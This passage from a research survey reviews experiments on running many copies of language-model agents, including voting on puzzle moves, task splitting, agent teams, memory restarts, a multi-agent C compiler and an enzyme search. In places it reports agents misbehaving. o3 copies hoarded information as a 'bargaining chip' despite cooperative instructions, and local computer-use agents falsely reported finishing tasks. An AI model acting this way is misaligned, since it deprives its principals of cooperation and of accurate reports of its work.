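Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. The success rate fell to 16% with 12 pieces on each side and to zero with 13, which takes 195 moves. On most moves the model made almost no mistakes, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it lost count in a long run of identical red pieces.

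Giving the copies slightly more to do helped. When the copies disagreed about a move, Pushkin and Abbé had them predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and took a vote on the disputed move. A copy that failed when it started from a position could often find the right move there if it started one move earlier. The change raised the success rate with 13 pieces on each side from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so a mixed group might do better than copies of one model.

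The smallest possible steps are therefore not always best. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a similar theoretical trade-off. Simpler steps are easier to get right, but an unnecessarily long plan creates more chances to make a mistake.

### When the model has to find the split itself

Cognizant's own summary of the million-step run, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, but the puzzle is more than a century old and many textbooks give its solution. The run therefore didn't test whether copies can split a problem that nobody has split before, which is what Yudkowsky's test case was about. It also didn't test whether they would notice that they had chosen a bad split.

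Meyerson and colleagues took a small step toward this with multiplication. Some copies proposed ways to break a calculation into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and each simpler calculation could be split again. With enough voting, the system correctly solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, which was better than one copy did alone. The copies had to choose the splits, but long multiplication was already a widely taught way to break up such problems.

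*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gave models more freedom by keeping a long text outside the model and letting it write code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and send pieces to helpers. In one test, the model had to compare almost every pair of entries in a text of about 24,000 words. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, although the text was short enough for it to read in one go. It scored 43.9 when it could use code but had no helpers, and 58.0 with helpers from a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. When the helpers could call further helpers, the score rose to 76.0.

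The same researchers also compared splits that a model found for itself with splits that people suggested. They used a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 tried the problems alone, then with code and helpers, and then with code, helpers and hints about how to split them. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Subject | Alone | Finding its own split | With hints |
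|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The model's overall score rose by 12 points when it found its own split, and the hints added another 15. In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse with its own splits than with none. The large gains in logic and chess may have come mostly from code, which the model didn't have when it worked alone. These results are the best evidence here that a good split is valuable and that a capable model can miss it, even in problems people deliberately built out of parts.

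Adding more levels of helpers can also lower scores. On another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.0 with one level of helpers and 26.0 with two. The model often made mistakes in its code, and helpers that wrote their own code added more.

Information also gets lost between levels. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates that each level passes on only about 54% of the findings, based on 600 records of AI research agents at work and other data on how well agents understand each other's instructions. At that rate, a tree with six levels would deliver about 2%. The estimated best depth is two or three levels. Splitting can still save money on large jobs, because a single agent's token bill grows faster than the number of findings. Above about 400 findings, two levels deliver more than one agent for the same money.

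Training can make models better at splitting tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model splitting tasks, and its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28%. The training was pure imitation, so models can learn at least some of this skill by copying. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn when to solve a subproblem themselves and when to pass it to another copy. That copy sees only the question it receives and can call copies of its own. This setup is close to a working version of HCH, with a model in place of Hugh.

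## Experiments that give a fixed model more copies or more time

Besides splitting a task into small pieces, researchers have let every copy try the whole task, or let a group of copies divide the work among themselves. These experiments keep the model the same and increase the number of copies or the working time, so they come closest to testing what quantity can achieve at a fixed level of quality.

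### Repeated attempts

If a model has a probability *q* of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*q*), 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 300 give a 95% chance. If *q* is zero, no number of attempts is enough, so Dearnaley's distinction between unlikely and impossible problems applies here too.

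Most tests include problems that a model solves at different rates. For example, it might solve a third of the problems in half of its attempts, another third in 1% of its attempts, and the rest never.

| Attempts per problem | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems solved | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
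| 300 | 100% | 95% | 0% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The score rises over hundreds of attempts, because the hard problems take many tries to solve, and then levels off at two-thirds. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how scores grow with the number of attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Later researchers have tried to explain the shape of these curves and where they level off, and have studied how best to divide a computing budget between more attempts and larger models.

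These scores count a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the attempts. Using that answer requires a verifier, such as a test, proof checker or judge, to pick it out. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, choosing at random among 300 attempts still gives only a 1% chance. A majority vote would almost certainly pick a wrong answer, unless nearly all the wrong answers differed from each other. Voting worked in the million-step puzzle because each copy was right on almost every move.

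The verifier has to be more reliable when success is rarer. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of attempts succeed, 300 attempts produce about three right answers, and the verifier accepts those and about three wrong ones. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, about 99% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests can be reliable enough, but most work has no comparable check. Of the fields that Cotton-Barratt expected cheap AI labour to transform, only software engineering has automatic tests for much of its output.

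Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested how well models do at web search, programming, mathematical reasoning and using other software when they have no verifier. Making four attempts instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by about 50% on average, in relative terms. But the models often failed to pick out the right attempt, whether they judged each one separately, compared them in pairs or took a vote. Sometimes having more attempts to choose from made the final answer worse. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than models judging their own work. Li and colleagues suspect that reasoning like a model's own is easier for it to assess.

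Many tasks have a score instead of a right answer, for example the speed of a program, and the verifier simply keeps the best attempt. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is:

μ + σ*a*

Here *a* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *N* attempts beats the average one. It is 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. The first ten attempts help more than the next 90, and going from 100 to 200 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Repetition helps most when a model's results vary a lot, and hardly at all when they are all about equally good.

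### Teams that share their work

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from this formula and asked whether copies do better alone or together. They gave 12 tasks to agents (copies that can use tools and work through many steps) running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. The tasks included writing fast programs for graphics chips, finding the source of polluted groundwater and filling gaps in a computer-checked proof. Agents had 12 hours for most tasks, and automatic judges scored the results.

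The researchers compared 100 agents each working alone, as one large team, and as ten separate teams of ten. Each arrangement's result was the best score that any of its agents or teams achieved. Team members shared a forum where they could post what they had tried and how well it worked, but they had no manager or assigned roles.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27%. Much of that advantage comes from the proof, where the best team filled 55% of the gaps and the best lone agent filled 19%. Without the proof, the average advantage would be about 12%. Working together probably helped so much on this task because once one agent fills a gap, the others don't have to.

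The best score depends on both the average and the spread, as in a task where agents wrote a program to classify items in a network. Lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts that the best of 100 would score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92. The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. Having ten draws instead of 100 lowers the expected best score by only about one standard deviation, while the average team scored more than two standard deviations (of the lone agents' scores) above the average agent. The formula correctly predicted whether lone agents or teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, though it works less well when scores are far from a bell curve.

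A verifier can choose the best result from several small teams, but one large team produces only one result, so it has to do much better on average than a small team to win. Wang and colleagues compared the two setups on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. A single team also did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Agents readily copied each other's best solutions. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of its discovery. The researchers think that copying spreads good ideas in a small team but leads a large one to settle on a single approach too early. The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one or two runs of the 100-agent team per task. The forum's index also showed large teams only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

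A much larger team did keep improving in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). Each agent received a finished program that it could run but not read, and the team had six hours to write new source code that behaved the same way. The agents were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and had no manager. Each one announced which part it would work on, wrote and tested it, merged it into the shared code and chose another part. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the team's code passed on five very difficult programs.

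| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% |
| 8 | 20.68% |
| 32 | 26.52% |
| 128 | 28.78% |

Zhan and colleagues ran up to 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. The share of tests passed rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The group of 128 was also faster than the single agent. After half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started, it had passed 30% of the tests. The single agent had not reached that level after two hours.

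This is the best-controlled evidence in this section that adding more agents helps, but the gains are small compared with the extra computation. Every agent had the same time limit, so total computation grew with the size of the group. On the five programs, 128 agents used up to 128 times as much computation as one agent and passed about one and a half times as many tests. Zhan and colleagues report neither costs nor repeated runs. They also did not compare the group with 128 agents who each wrote a whole program, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from cooperation.

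The two experiments' results for large teams probably differ because of their tasks. A document converter has hundreds of features, and an agent that adds one improves the shared program whatever the others are doing. Speeding up one small program depends more on finding a good idea, and the hundredth agent is likely to try something another has already tried.

### How much organisation matters

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote the missing code for 16 software libraries. A manager divided each job among several engineers, all copies of the same model, who worked in one shared copy of the code. The software rejects an engineer's change if any file that engineer has read has since been modified, and shows the engineer what is different. The usual practice is to give each engineer a separate copy of the code and merge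 the results at the end. By then, two engineers may have made incompatible choices, such as giving the same function different inputs.

With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single agent's code passed 20.7% of the tests. Four engineer agents passed 24.6% when they worked on separate copies of the code and 46.2% when they shared one copy. Adding three agents therefore gained about 4 percentage points, and having all four share a copy gained another 22.

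Once the organisation was good, adding engineers also helped. Raising the limit from two engineers to eight increased the share of tests passed from 38.2% to 69.7%. The cost rose from $199 to $429, while the time stayed at around 13 hours. Most of the gain from the last four engineers came from two large libraries with thousands of tests. On small libraries, the manager often left engineers unused and never assigned more than two. With every library weighted equally, the shared arrangement did better than a single agent when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly worse with the study's two other models.

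Combining what many copies have learned is another problem of organisation. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write notes about each task they attempt. Another call to the model then merges the notes into a guide for later tasks. Agents using this guide scored 87.0% on a test of financial calculations when the model merged one agent's notes at a time, but 72.5% when it merged the notes of 100 agents at once. The notes were short enough for the model to read them all, but the guide shrank from 264 entries to 21, keeping general reminders but losing most of the specific, useful advice.

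The remedy was to merge the notes in small groups and then merge the results, much like a tree of helpers. On a set of tasks that involve operating apps, merging 40 agents' notes at once scored 55.7%, and merging them in groups scored 65.8%. Merging in groups took 7 minutes, while merging one agent's notes at a time took 86 minutes and cost almost the same.

The best structure depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a lone agent with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, structure and test. Each group had the same total computation as a lone agent, so each member had less. Groups with a central coordinator did 81% better than a lone agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a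 lone agent.

The coordinators helped partly by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times for agents working independently and 4.4 times for groups with a coordinator. However, Wang and colleagues found that a manager made things worse. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The managed workers could not talk to each other and had to wait for the manager, who became a bottleneck. A coordinator seems to help when the work needs checking but hurt when workers mainly need to learn what the others have discovered.

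The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from these results chose the best structure for 87% of held-out cases. It explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking structures than at predicting their scores.

An organisation also has to account for its workers' motives, even when they are all copies. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies would help each other when they lost nothing by helping. Each of ten agents held some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task. An agent could send a piece to another and still keep it, and all ten had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others asked for completed 204 tasks.

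Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks. The less capable o3-mini managed 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 79%. When software answered every request for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its copies could do the work but had failed to share information. Their private notes described information as leverage or a "bargaining chip". A small payment for each piece shared nearly tripled their output. The copies engaged in office politics despite instructions to cooperate, although Christiano and colleagues had expected copies to be free of it.

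Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group from 10 agents to 20. Total completed tasks rose for seven of the eight models, but the number per agent fell for six. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 132 tasks to 204, which is 23% fewer per agent. The simple program lost only 2% per agent, so the game itself was hardly more difficult for larger groups. The two models whose number per agent did not fall, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, had completed the fewest tasks in groups of 10.

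### More time for each copy

A developer can also keep the number of copies the same and let each one work longer. In a February 2026 study of general agents, Li and colleagues did this by telling an agent to continue whenever it tried to stop. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, but sometimes fell from the start. When Qwen3-235B searched the web, for example, its scores improved until it had accumulated about 112,000 tokens of text, but not from there to 128,000. Agents given more time sometimes got questions wrong that they had answered correctly with less. Having the agent summarise its progress did not remove the plateau. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, especially in programming, but they still levelled off.

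Small models have the same problem. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave 361 ordinary computer tasks to models that can run on a user's own hardware. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 barely changed how many tasks most of them completed. The agents ran out of steps less often, but they more often wrongly reported that they had finished, which a higher limit can't fix.

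In Wang and colleagues' network task, adding a second agent for six hours raised the score more than giving one agent six more hours. A single agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two separate agents scored 57.6 after six hours each. A team of two did about as well, so at this size the benefit came from the second attempt rather than from working together.

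These plateaus would be harder to remove if they came from a limit on the model's ability than if they came from a bad working habit. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that habit explains much of the plateauing. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open Chinese model, four tasks in which it could keep improving its solution, including a programming contest and a program for a simulated chip. As an agent's record of past attempts grew, it thought less before each change and made smaller changes. In the contest, agents began by altering around 100 lines of code at a time, but after about $4 of computing a lone agent was altering only a few.

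On the chip task, lone agents spent about two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced nothing to test. They usually ended these turns by saying they could not improve the program any further. One agent said this when its program took 1,710 clock cycles, but later got it down to 1,644. A team that cleared its memory reached 1,077. The lone agents got stuck after only a few dollars' worth of computing, whereas Bostrom worried that a very fast mind might fall into a rut after thousands of subjective years.

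The remedy was to delete everything except the best solution so far and start again with fresh copies. Tan and colleagues tested this on the contest by either continuing or restarting stalled runs. Every agent then made 30 more attempts.

| Agents | Gain from continuing | Cost | Gain from restarting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
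| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Restarting worked better in all three cases and cost just over half as much, because the fresh copies had less to read. The gains varied widely over three repetitions, so the order of the three rows is uncertain. But a single agent got about half the team's gain for less than a quarter of the cost, which suggests that clearing the memory matters at least as much as working in a team.

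Across all four tasks, a team that restarted three times did 22% better than one agent and 10% better than four separate agents with the same budget. Neither the single agent nor the separate agents restarted, so teamwork can't account for the whole difference. Each restart also helped less than the one before. In the contest, the first restart raised the team's average score by 11.2% and the third by 1.7%.

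These plateaus also limit what speed can achieve. If an agent stops improving after six hours, running it ten times as fast means it reaches the same plateau in 36 minutes. Restarts delay the plateau, and a faster copy can fit more of them into a day. But thought experiments about minds that do centuries of useful work in an afternoon assume that a mind can keep making progress for centuries, and no current model comes close to that in these tests.

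### When a better model does more

Copies of a weak model can sometimes match a stronger one at the same cost. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the computer-checked proof, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams filled 52.0% of the gaps, compared with 47.9% for five GPT-5.6-sol agents. The stronger model's scores were consistently high, so running it again added little.

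On other tasks, no realistic number of copies would close the gap. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents attack a web browser and are scored from 0 to 16 on how far they get. The best of 100 lone Qwen agents scored 6, and the best of ten Qwen teams scored 7. Agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 16 both alone and in teams. The average Qwen team scored 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so 16 is more than 11 standard deviations above the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, even billions more Qwen teams would almost certainly not reach 16.

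Teams also add less when the model is better. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams beat lone agents on three of eight tasks and tied on three. Lone agents were slightly ahead on the proof and the browser task, though both groups eventually reached the maximum score on the browser task. Kim and colleagues similarly found that, with total computation held fixed, extra agents tended to lower the score once a lone agent could already do more than 45% of a test. Companies can therefore often get more by waiting a few months for the next model than by building an elaborate team around the present one. If the imitation ceiling held, there would be no better model to wait for, and the main ways left to improve results would be adding copies and organising them better.

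None of the models in these experiments is a pure imitator, because their developers also trained them by reinforcement learning. The results could therefore be too optimistic for imitators, which have had less practice at using tools and finishing long tasks, or too pessimistic, since weaker models often gain more from extra copies. The bargaining by o3's copies is also hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning may have encouraged it, but o3 could also have learned it by imitating people, who bargain with useful information and have written a great deal about how to do it.

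The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of how many copies could make up for missing reinforcement learning. In Byrnes's invented example, a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a difficult proof after learning from text and a 30% chance after reinforcement learning. An imitator would need about 357 independent attempts to have a 30% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker could identify any correct proof. No comparable checker exists for a business plan or legal advice, so users would have to choose among the 357 drafts themselves.

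## Large groups observed at work

Few people can afford to run a big project twice to see what difference the number of workers makes. Most of what is known about large groups pursuing one hard goal therefore comes from projects run once, with no comparison group.

| Project | Workers | Time | Cost | Human guidance | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game against Garry Kasparov, 1999 | More than 50,000 people | Four months | Unpaid volunteers | Four appointed experts recommended moves | None, though players could consult chess programs |
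| C compiler, early 2026 | 16 agents | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher wrote tests and assigned some roles | Test suites and an existing compiler |
| Rebuilding a video game's code, 2026 | 4 agents | About three months | About 500 billion tokens | Messages from the developer | Automatic builds |
| Search for new enzyme systems, 2026 | 949 agent sessions | 21.5 hours | 215.6 million tokens | A research brief, then directed follow-up | None for whether a find was new or useful |

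### A crowd against the world chess champion

In 1999, Microsoft's gaming site hosted a chess game between Kasparov, then world champion, and anyone who wanted to play him. People from over 75 countries joined the World Team, which chose each of Black's moves by plurality vote. The game lasted 62 moves, and each side had about a day to choose each move.

Most voters were far too weak to challenge Kasparov, so the organisers appointed four young experts to recommend and explain moves. Players also argued on a public message board, where grandmasters from a chess school in St Petersburg posted analysis.

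Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American and one of the four experts, became the team's unofficial leader. On the tenth move she suggested a new queen move, and the crowd voted for it. Kasparov later said that he lost control of the game at that point and wasn't sure whether he was winning or losing. Krush combined other people's analysis with her own, and for the next 40 moves the crowd almost always took her advice.

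Then the system began to fail. The crowd rejected her recommendation on move 51, amid complaints that some people were voting more than once. Her analysis reached the site too late on move 58, and the voters chose a different move and resigned four moves later. Kasparov still said he had never put as much effort into a game and called it "the greatest game in the history of chess". Analysts continued to argue about where Black had missed a draw.

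Did the crowd play better than its best member? Chess ratings give a rough idea. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in July 1999, during his game against the World Team. Krush's peaked at 2502, 14 years later. A player rated 349 points below an opponent has an expected score of 12%, or about one draw and three losses in four games. The World Team appears to have played better than that, even though Kasparov was reading its message board.

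But chess ratings come from games in which players have minutes per move and no help. The World Team had a day per move and chess programs, and some of its members had higher ratings than Krush. The team probably played better than any of its members would have under tournament conditions. Nobody knows whether it played better than its strongest grandmaster would have with a day per move and the same computers, and one game is a small sample.

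Any gains the crowd made probably came from discussion and from having someone sort good suggestions from bad ones, while voting added little. The voters did well while they followed Krush and lost soon after they stopped, which fits the experiments in which choosing among many attempts was harder than producing them.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. This one is 100,000 lines long and can compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and it can compile and run the video game Doom.

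The agents had no manager and could communicate only through shared files. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged its changes into the shared code and deleted the file. A fresh copy then started on another task. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million.

At 50 tokens a second, one agent would need 32 days to write 140 million tokens, and 16 agents would need two days. The project took two weeks, so the agents must have spent most of that time on other things, such as reading and running tests. Faster writing would have saved them two days at most. A single agent at that speed could not have written as much in two weeks, though it might not have needed to, because it would have had no conflicting changes to resolve.

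InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that involved some human intervention. Carlini, who ran the project, wrote none of the compiler, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that the agents used to judge their progress. He wrote that the check on their work has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise they solve the wrong problem. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic tests to stop it. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

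His most important contribution came when extra agents stopped helping. At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents got no further than one.

Carlini got around this with GCC, a well-established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handle the rest. If the result worked, the problem was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents could hand more of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would narrow 1,000 files to one in ten rounds. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files, although some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding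 those took further work.

A person therefore found the way of dividing the work that made 16 agents useful again, and it depended on GCC, a finished compiler that people had already built. Someone writing a new kind of program would have no finished version to compare it with. The agents had no internet access, but C compilers are among the best-documented programs, and Claude had almost certainly read the code of several during training.

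Carlini calls the agents' Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert might write. Programs built with the compiler run less efficiently than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents never managed to produce a working version of one small component that Linux needs to start up on ordinary PCs, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke something else. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, without much success.

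In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison takes from the review is that AI automates the writing of software, which makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini's experience fits this point. He got a large program for $20,000, or 20 cents a line, and says it would have cost him far more to write himself, but he had to keep redesigning the conditions the agents worked in.

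### Four agents that worked for three months

Another coding project used fewer agents over a much longer period. A developer set three agents to reconstruct the source code of a popular shooting game from the finished program, with a fourth to review their work. The agents worked through a list of tasks, one for each source file, and exchanged messages with each other and the developer in a chat channel. SnipVote's *500B tokens later* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of the developer's post, reports that the reconstruction was roughly 80% complete after about three months. The rebuilt game starts, shows its main menu and loads maps.

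The project used 500 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as the compiler needed, but the agents did not necessarily do 200 times as much thinking. Over 90 days, the total averages about 16,000 tokens per second for each agent, while the best models write around 50. Unless each agent ran many model instances in parallel, well over 99% of the tokens must have been text that the agents read, much of it probably the same text repeatedly. Estimates that convert tokens into human workdays can be badly wrong if they include tokens the agents only read.

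The developer also found that functions an agent had decompiled earlier stayed in its memory after they were out of date and misled it. The agents originally condensed their notes when their memory was 90% full. The developer lowered this threshold to 42%, which saved tokens and kept the agents focused. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found in controlled tests that clearing an agent's memory helped it more than letting it continue.

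### The search that found an enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found something new in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why using many agents might help. Ordinary software can search billions of sequences, but only for features specified in advance. Experts can notice other oddities, but there are too few of them to read databases that double in size every four years.

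*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which agents running on Claude Mythos 5 started from one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

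The find came from a side line of investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats, checked for similar known systems and searched for earlier papers. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the phage produces separate short RNAs from the repeats. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

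The 950 agents often mentioned in news reports probably never all worked at the same time. The total of 215.6 million tokens is about 227,000 per session, close to Epoch AI's figure for a day of human thought. If the agents wrote all of those tokens at 50 a second, each session took about 76 minutes and an average of 56 agents were writing at any moment, though more may have been waiting for software to finish. On these assumptions, the copies did in less than one day what a single agent running the sessions in a row would have needed about 50 days to do, and the work amounted to roughly 900 human workdays of thought.

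Accounts differ on how much people guided the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the technical report describes two phases. The agents ran the first phase, which ended with the 19 reports, by themselves. In the second, the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

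Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team made the discovery first. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the New York Times story, he came across the enzymes in 2022, and the team knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had used that research to train later models.

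Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. No public evidence settles the dispute.

Other biologists questioned whether this was a discovery. *Media Monitor* also mentions a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. If so, the agents did the part that is easiest to divide among copies, and people did all the laboratory work that the hard part requires.

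If Mestre's account is right and nothing leaked, the case is a good example of human-quality work done quickly. A few specialists had already noticed the same pattern, and a group of copies found it independently in a day. That day isn't comparable to Mestre's four years, though, because his team was studying the enzymes, and spotting the repeats was only one step.

### What a second run could settle

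Only the compiler project offers any comparison between models, because Carlini had tried it with earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. A better model therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, but Carlini does not report how a single Opus 4.6 agent would have done with the same tests and budget, or whether 160 copies of Opus 4.5 could have done as well.

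The enzyme search has the same gap. One of its 949 sessions spotted the repeats. If every session had an equal and independent chance of spotting them, 100 sessions would have had about a 10% chance of success. But later sessions built on earlier ones, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Yoon and colleagues also trace the agent's behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A weaker model without those signals might have missed the pattern however many copies ran.

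Published successes are also a biased sample. Anthropic sells Claude and describes the enzyme search as one of its first research programmes in biology. An outsider can't tell how many of the other programmes found nothing.

These projects also don't show what a pure imitator could do, because Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning as well. That training may keep an agent working sensibly through hundreds of failed tests, or most of the necessary skill may come from the code and biology papers it was trained on. Anthropic could find out by giving Carlini's tests to a version of the model saved before reinforcement learning. At $20,000 a run, it could also afford to try runs with 1, 16 and 160 agents.

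## Economic models of research done by copies

Economists estimate what extra researchers would achieve by fitting simple formulas to the history of research. They can't rerun the past century with twice as many scientists, whereas Anthropic could rerun Carlini's compiler project with more agents. Forecasters now apply these formulas to AI systems that do AI research. The formulas suit human-quality copies because they measure research by the labour that goes into it and don't require the copies to be geniuses.

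### Why speed counts for more than numbers

In the simplest version, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

research output per year ∝ *s* × *N*^λ

Here *s* is the speed of each researcher, *N* is the number of researchers, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the parallelisation penalty. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers. Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's ideas, spend time coordinating, and can't build on results that nobody has yet. Speed has no such penalty, because a fast researcher still finishes each step before starting the next.

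With λ at 0.5, ten thousand copies at human speed produce 10,000^0.5 = 100 times as much as one human researcher. A hundred copies at 100 times human speed do the same total hours of thinking but produce 100 × 100^0.5 = 1,000 times as much. A higher λ means a smaller penalty for working in parallel, which narrows the gap. With λ at 0.8, the fast group produces only about 2.5 times as much as the slow one.

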